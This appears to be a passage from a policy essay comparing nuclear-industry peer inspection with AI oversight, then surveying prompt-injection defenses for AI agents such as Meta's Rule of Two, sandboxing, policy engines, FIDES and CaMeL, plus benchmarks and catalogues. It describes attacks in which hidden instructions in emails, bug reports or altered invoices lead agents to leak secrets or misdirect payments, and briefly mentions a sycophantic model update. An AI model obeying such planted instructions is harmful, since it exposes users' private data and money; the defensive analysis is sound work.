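The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979 also had a precedent. Eighteen months earlier, a valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve after about twenty minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer urged the company to send its customers new instructions, but the company had not sent them when the same sequence began at Three Mile Island. There the valve stayed open for more than two hours, and part of the core melted.

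By the end of that year, the US nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It collects reports of significant events from every plant, works out what went wrong and recommends changes. About every two years, a team that includes engineers from other utilities inspects each plant and checks, among other things, whether it has carried out earlier recommendations. A utility that hasn't acted on a warning therefore has to explain why to people who run similar reactors.

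INPO can't order a plant to do anything, so it relies on pressure from industry executives, the insurer and the regulator. It rates each plant and reveals the ratings to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting. The industry's own insurer has charged more for plants with poor ratings. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, can shut a plant down, as it did in 1987 at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, where INPO had been complaining of poor management for years without much effect. After the shutdown, INPO wrote a scathing letter to the utility's board, and the company's two top executives soon left. Joseph Rees, whose book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the fullest study of INPO, credits it with greatly improving safety but considers the regulator's power essential to its success.

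The industry's performance fits that view. A typical US reactor shut down automatically without warning about seven times a year in 1980 and less than once a year by the 2000s. Reactors produced about 56% of their possible output in 1980 and around 90% two decades later. But every US utility joined INPO, so there are no uninspected plants for comparison, and the regulator tightened its rules during the same years. Money may also have mattered. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that reactors ran about 10% better after states deregulated electricity and ownership became more concentrated.

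Peer inspection can also miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Neither INPO nor the regulator had caught it. The regulator had asked plants of this type to look for the kind of cracks that caused the leak by the end of 2001, then let Davis-Besse wait until February 2002.

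### Forcing adoption at AI labs

Peer inspection would fit the AI industry in some ways. There are few leading labs, a disaster at one would hurt the others, and their engineers could judge each other's work. But most US utilities in 1979 had local monopolies and lost nothing by helping each other, whereas an Anthropic engineer inspecting OpenAI would see the methods of a direct competitor. Independent auditors could inspect the labs instead. Illinois is the first state to require yearly audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor who visits several labs could learn which practices work, though confidentiality agreements may prevent them from sharing much of it.

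The audits' value will also depend on what the auditors check. Several state laws focus on making labs publish a safety framework, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In New York, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*). This makes labs keep their own promises, but doesn't make them adopt a remedy that another lab has found. It may even discourage specific promises, and Stelling and colleagues already found the frameworks full of phrases such as "may consider".

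A regulator could go further by issuing something like an airworthiness directive. After this year's accidents in cybersecurity tests, it could order every lab to block internet access at the network level before such a test, and to have someone outside the team that built the test confirm the block. An inspector could check this in an afternoon. An order to reduce sycophancy would be much harder to write, because nobody has a complete remedy and people disagree about where politeness ends and sycophancy begins. For failures of that kind, inspectors who can compare several labs' methods would be more useful than a fixed rule.

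California may be moving towards binding rules. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November the state published its next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

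Any such regulator would need people who can tell a good remedy from a bad one. The FAA has thousands of employees working on safety, and it still chose the wrong remedy for the 737 MAX. New York's AI office got its first full-time employee in September 2026, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026).

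## What could carry safety lessons from AI labs to product teams?

Even a well-staffed regulator would deal mainly with the leading labs. Few product teams that build on those labs' models have a safety specialist or the time to read research papers.

One lesson they need concerns agents that read text from strangers. Since a model may obey instructions hidden in that text, an agent that reads untrusted web pages should not also be free to send private data out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a rule for developers. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

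- It processes untrusted input.
- It can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Meta's example is an assistant that reads a user's email and sends replies. An attacker could send a spam message instructing it to collect private messages and forward them. The developer can prevent this by letting the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, by keeping it away from the real inbox, or by having a person check each draft before it goes out. If an agent needs all three properties, Meta calls for human supervision or some other reliable check. The rule covers only the worst results of prompt injection, so an agent that follows it may still repeat false information planted on a web page.

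### Four ways to deliver the lesson

Suppose a team of five has two weeks to add an agent to a customer-support product. The lesson could reach them in several forms:

| Form | What the team has to do | If the team does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Warning in documentation | Find the page, recognise its own product in the description and redesign the agent | The agent ships with all three properties |
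| Catalogue entry | Know that the problem has a name, look it up and turn general advice into a design | The agent ships with all three properties |
| Automated test | Install the test, adapt it to the agent's tools, run it many times and fix what fails | The agent ships with all three properties, unless a failed test blocks the release |
| Default in the toolkit | Nothing, until a feature needs all three properties and somebody has to change a setting | The agent can't send private data out |

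OpenAI uses both a warning and a safe default for its coding agent, Codex. When the cloud version got internet access in June 2025, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that it was "off by default" and that people should read about the risks carefully (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Codex agent internet access*). OpenAI's documentation page *Agent internet access* describes one such risk, a bug report containing an instruction to run a script that sends details of the latest code change to an attacker's server. A team that never reads this page is still protected, because by default its agent has no internet connection while it works.

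Developers who build their own agents get less help. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises them to run the agent's code on isolated machines and to allow connections only to approved addresses. The advice is sound, but each team has to implement it itself.

Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, is less cautious by default. It lets an agent use every tool without asking the user, and Microsoft tells developers to add approval for risky tools themselves. In May 2026 the company added FIDES, a much stronger protection that tracks where data came from. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), FIDES is experimental and developers have to turn it on. They also have to label their data sources, and the framework treats any tool they forget to label as trusted and public.

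A hurried team could therefore turn FIDES on, forget to label the tool that fetches web pages, and have no protection against those pages. Microsoft has asked users whether FIDES should treat unlabelled tools as untrusted instead. The wwwthreads developers missed four fields, which suggests that it should.

### Permissions, isolation and approval

The simplest protection is to give an agent only the tools it needs. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends replacing general commands with narrower ones. For example, the command `find` searches for files but can also run programs on the files it finds. An agent that only needs to search should get a tool that can only search.

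A developer can also run the agent in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and networks it can reach. Codex does this by default for tasks on a user's own computer, according to OpenAI's *Sandboxing*. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says the standard setting blocks network access.

A team that turns on internet access for the cloud version can list the permitted sites and allow only requests meant for fetching information. Restricting requests this way would stop the attack in OpenAI's example, which uses a request meant for sending data. But a request to fetch a page can carry stolen data in the page's address, as happened in the image leaks, so the list of permitted sites matters too.

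The toolkit can require the user's confirmation for actions with serious consequences. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) describes a "policy engine", ordinary software that checks each action before the agent carries it out. It might block purchases over $500 and require confirmation for those between $100 and $500. The engine runs outside the model, so a prompt injection can't change its limits.

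People get tired of approving things, however. If an agent asks its user to approve 40 actions a day and one in 10,000 is an attack, the user will see an attack about once every 250 days. By then they will probably be clicking "yes" without reading. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* concedes that human approval scales poorly and makes people less vigilant, so a toolkit should reserve it for rare and serious actions. Codex always asks before using a connected tool whose author has marked it as destructive, but this protects the user only if the author marked it correctly.

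Sample code can also spread such protections. Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* describes a customer-support agent that Google has open-sourced. Its design assumes that an attacker may control the model, and safeguards outside the model verify its actions. A team that builds on the sample gets these safeguards, but if it pastes in the code, it won't automatically get later fixes.

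### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

Stronger designs limit what can happen if malicious text fools the model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six such designs. In all of them, once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

In the simplest design, the agent only picks from a fixed list, such as showing a customer their last order or opening the password page, and never sees what the action returns. A less restrictive design has the agent write its whole plan before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to the boss, the plan might be:

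```
schedule = calendar.read(today)
email.send(schedule, to = "boss@company.com")
```

When an agent is asked to send a user's schedule to their boss, it can fix the steps and the address before it opens the calendar. Instructions hidden in a calendar entry then can't add a step or change the address. Bound parameters protect a database in much the same way, but the agent's protection is weaker. If a model rewrites the schedule before sending it, the hidden instructions can still change what the boss reads.

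An agent can't plan every task in advance. For example, if a user asks it to set up a meeting only if someone has requested one in the latest emails, it can't decide what to do until the emails have been read. In a design proposed by Willison, a second, "quarantined" model without any tools reads them. If the developer restricts that model's answer to yes or no, a malicious email can cause a false "yes" but can't pass an instruction to the agent.

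The same idea works for sorting job applications. If a separate model scores each résumé, a dishonest applicant can raise their own score but can't lower anyone else's.

FIDES combines a quarantined model with labels on data. Every piece of data has one label for whether its source is trusted and another for who may see it. Microsoft's example is an agent that deals with bug reports on a public website. An attacker writes a report with hidden instructions to open `.env`, a file that often contains passwords, and post its contents as a comment:

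```
agent reads the report   -> session is untrusted, public
agent reads .env         -> session is untrusted, private
agent posts a comment    -> blocked: comments are public
```

The model may be completely fooled, but it still can't publish the passwords. The labels can also prevent leaks when nobody is attacking. Suppose that Alex's assistant reads an email from Priya containing sales figures and another from Marco, who isn't allowed to see those figures yet. Anything the assistant writes from both emails may go only to people who could read both:

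```
{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}
```

The assistant therefore can't answer Marco without Alex's approval. If Priya had copied Marco on the original email, Marco would be in both sets and the reply could go out automatically.

This caution can also block harmless work. Once the bug-report agent has read one untrusted report, the whole session remains untrusted until the developer removes the report. Until then, the agent can't use any tool that refuses untrusted input.

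### How much usefulness is lost

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which was designed at Microsoft, and tests it on AgentDojo. AgentDojo is a public suite of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and messaging software, with attacks hidden in the data. The table shows the results with GPT-4o, with completion rates averaged over the four kinds of software.

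| Agent | Successful attacks | Tasks completed when nobody attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 50% |

FIDES completed about two fifths fewer tasks than an unprotected agent, which is the more natural comparison for a product team that already has one. Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8 points more than an ordinary agent when both had the policy checks. With a better model, OpenAI's o1, that advantage grew to 16 points, so today's models would probably lose fewer tasks.

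The zeros also come from favourable conditions. Costa and colleagues labelled a type of data as untrusted if AgentDojo hid at least one attack in it. A product team doesn't know where attackers will hide their instructions, so it has to either label more data as untrusted and complete fewer tasks, or risk trusting data that contains an attack.

CaMeL, a related system whose designers include Christoph Kern, has the agent write a small program before reading any untrusted data. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. This suggests that strong protection doesn't have to make an agent fail half its tasks. CaMeL and FIDES were tested under different conditions, so the results don't prove that CaMeL is better.

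A broader comparison is less encouraging. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, tested eight defences on tasks in which the agent has to act on what it finds. None was secure, useful and fast at once:

- Progent, which restricts tools by policy, nearly eliminated attacks that tried to make the agent use a different tool, but the agent completed fewer than 30% of its tasks.
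- Task Shield, which has another model check whether each action serves the user's request, took more than three times as long as an undefended agent.
- Defences that only reword or rearrange the prompt cost almost nothing and gave little protection.

None of the defences reliably stopped attacks that falsified data the agent was supposed to use. If the user asks the agent to pay an invoice and an attacker has altered the account number, the agent uses the right tool for the task but sends the money to the wrong account. Wang, Li and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so their exact figures are out of date. But a check on which tools an agent may use would miss the altered account number however good the model was.

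A toolkit maker that turned on strict protection for everyone would break many customers' agents. This is probably one reason FIDES is still optional a year after Costa and colleagues published it.

### Turning a past failure into a test

In 2025 researchers demonstrated an attack on coding assistants connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The attacker posted a bug report in a public project, asking for information from the victim's private project. An assistant with access to both could read the report, fetch the private data and post it publicly.

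A developer can turn this into a test by setting up one public and one private project. The developer puts a unique string of characters in the private project, plants a malicious report in the public one, and asks the agent to handle the open reports. A short program then searches the agent's public comments for the string. The team can repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the tools.

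One successful run proves little, because a model may behave differently each time. If an agent leaks the string in 2% of runs, then

```
chance of no leak in 20 runs  = 0.98^20  = about 67%
chance of no leak in 149 runs = 0.98^149 = about 5%
```

The test also has to check that the agent did its job, since an agent that refuses every request never leaks anything. Díaz and colleagues say that Google reruns tests for old failures to check that its fixes still work, and tries variations on known attacks.

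Several test suites are open to anyone. AgentDojo, Agent Security Bench and InjecAgent test agents that use tools, while BIPIA and OpenPI mainly test a model's written answers. Wang, Li and colleagues found that all five build their attacks from fixed templates, although 14 of the 37 attack papers they reviewed used automatic searches for the most effective wording. A defence can therefore do well on these tests and still fail against a more determined attacker.

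Tests can become outdated quickly. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute reported that its new attacks on an agent in AgentDojo succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. That October, *The Attacker Moves Second*, by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, described attacks tailored to 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Newer suites such as *AutoDojo* (2026), a "generative benchmark", are designed to avoid depending on a fixed list of attacks.

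Developers can also train a model on public tests, or adjust its instructions until the known attacks fail. The agent then passes without becoming much safer. Private tests such as Gray Swan's avoid this, but a product team can't run them on its own agent. A test's maintainers could publish the simulated software and some of the attacks, and regularly replace the unpublished attacks.

Automatic scoring also needs checking. AgentDojo counted 20 successful attacks against the ordinary agent with policy checks, but Costa and colleagues examined them by hand and found no real successes. In some cases, AgentDojo had scored an attack as successful even though the policy had blocked the action.

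### AI entries in CWE, OWASP and ATLAS

In April 2026 MITRE added a view called "Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products" to CWE. The release created two categories for the view but no new weaknesses, so the view mostly makes existing entries easier to find. Version 5.0 lets an entry give separate advice for different phases of building an AI system.

CWE already has an entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427. It covers products that build prompts from outside text in such a way that the model can't distinguish that text from the developer's instructions. Its title begins "Improper Neutralization", like that of the SQL injection entry, which wrongly suggests that there is a proper way to neutralize the text.

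The rule about three properties also fits poorly in a catalogue of mistakes. Reading the web, opening private files and sending email are all legitimate features, and the danger comes from combining them. No single line of code is wrong, so a developer looking for a mistake to label may not find one.

OWASP's Top 10 for large language model applications is shorter and probably better known. Prompt injection ranks first. The 2025 edition also includes "excessive agency", which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs. This is close to Meta's lesson. In December 2025 OWASP added a separate list for agents. Microsoft began its announcement of FIDES by citing prompt injection's top ranking, which suggests that the list at least helps get attention.

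OWASP's practical advice is uneven. Its guidance on agents, reproduced in Y-Security's *AI Agent Security Cheat Sheet*, recommends marking the boundary between instructions and data, filtering out known attack phrases and considering a separate model call for untrusted content. The separate call resembles the quarantined model. Marking the boundary gave negligible protection in the tests by Wang, Li and colleagues, so a team that relied on that part of the advice could still be exposed.

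MITRE's ATLAS catalogues what attackers do to AI systems and includes case studies. Security teams can use it to plan simulated attacks and decide what to monitor. It can help a team imagine how an attacker might use an agent's own tools to send data out, but someone still has to redesign the agent to prevent this. There is little evidence on how many product teams consult any of the three catalogues.

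### Training the behaviour into the model

A lab can also train the model itself to resist prompt injection. Díaz and colleagues describe showing a model many examples during training and teaching it to ignore or report them. The improvement reaches every product that uses the new model, including those whose developers have never heard of the problem. Gray Swan found a gap between Google's newest models and Nvidia's, which suggests that a team can gain a good deal of protection just by choosing a different model.

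However, trained behaviour can fail unpredictably, and a product team can't inspect it like a list of permitted sites. It may also change with the next version, as it did when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o more flattering. A team that depends on the model's resistance has to rerun its tests before each upgrade.

The average rate at which a model resists attacks can also understate the danger. Suppose a model resists 99% of the attacks in a test. An attacker who finds one wording from the other 1% can send it to every product that uses the model, and it may work in most of them.

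Google combines trained resistance with fixed rules. A fixed rule can't easily distinguish a user's request to email a summary of a document from an attacker's. A model can judge this from the context, but an attacker may fool it, so the policy engine limits the damage. The framework is partly a statement of intent, and Díaz and Olive (2025) call it "aspirational" in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, a summary of the same work.

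Beurer-Kellner and colleagues are more pessimistic. They doubt that general-purpose agents can give reliable security guarantees while they depend on the current kind of language model, and they advise developers to build agents for particular jobs. The disagreement is partly about what customers will accept. Narrow agents are much easier to secure, but labs and their customers are spending heavily on general ones.

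### Buyers, auditors and insurers

A product team may not do any of this unless somebody asks. Buyers could ask a vendor which of Meta's three properties its agent has at once, and what enforces the limit. A vendor with a working policy could demonstrate it in a few minutes by planting a fake secret and a malicious web page. It is hard to find evidence that purchasing contracts commonly require this.

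Experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance among improvements to AI security, and protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh. Both recommendations could bring business to some of the paper's authors, so the rankings deserve some caution. The audits that Illinois will require of large developers won't cover a small company that builds an agent on someone else's model.

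Insurers have begun to treat AI as a separate risk. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. A start-up called AIUC sells insurance for AI agents that pass an audit against its own security standard. In principle, an insurer could charge less for an agent that can't both read strangers' text and send private data out. To set the right discount, the insurer would need years of claims data, which this new market doesn't yet have.

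### Dependence on a few suppliers

The main objection to safe defaults is that they give a few suppliers a lot of control and spread any mistakes those suppliers make. Microsoft promises that agents built with one of its kits will "automatically inherit" its security and governance protections. This is convenient for a small team, but the agents will also inherit any gaps in those protections.

Codex's internet settings are a small example. A team that turns on internet access can choose a preset list of about 70 sites programmers commonly use, including GitHub. PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex securely across every platform and use case* warns that the preset still lets attackers extract data and that researchers have demonstrated how. PromptArmor is a security company with an interest in finding such problems, but the danger is plausible because anyone can open a GitHub account and receive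 data there. Every team that relied on the preset would have the same weakness.

Control over defaults also has commercial value. The company that writes the list of permitted sites decides which services an agent can use without extra work, and could favour its own services. A supplier may also relax a default because customers complain about lost features, which would make thousands of products less safe without their developers deciding anything.

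These are good reasons to keep defaults open to inspection and easy to replace. Microsoft has released some of its labelling software as open source. It also wants to add the labels to the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, so that a team could combine tools and policies from different suppliers. But if every team had to write its own protections, the result would mostly be more mistakes, in products that nobody examines. When many teams use the same list, outsiders have a reason to study it, and the supplier can fix it for all of them.

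The objection is harder to answer when the default is the model's own behaviour. An outsider can read a list of 70 sites in a few minutes, but a lab's training may leave thousands of products with the same blind spot that nobody can see.
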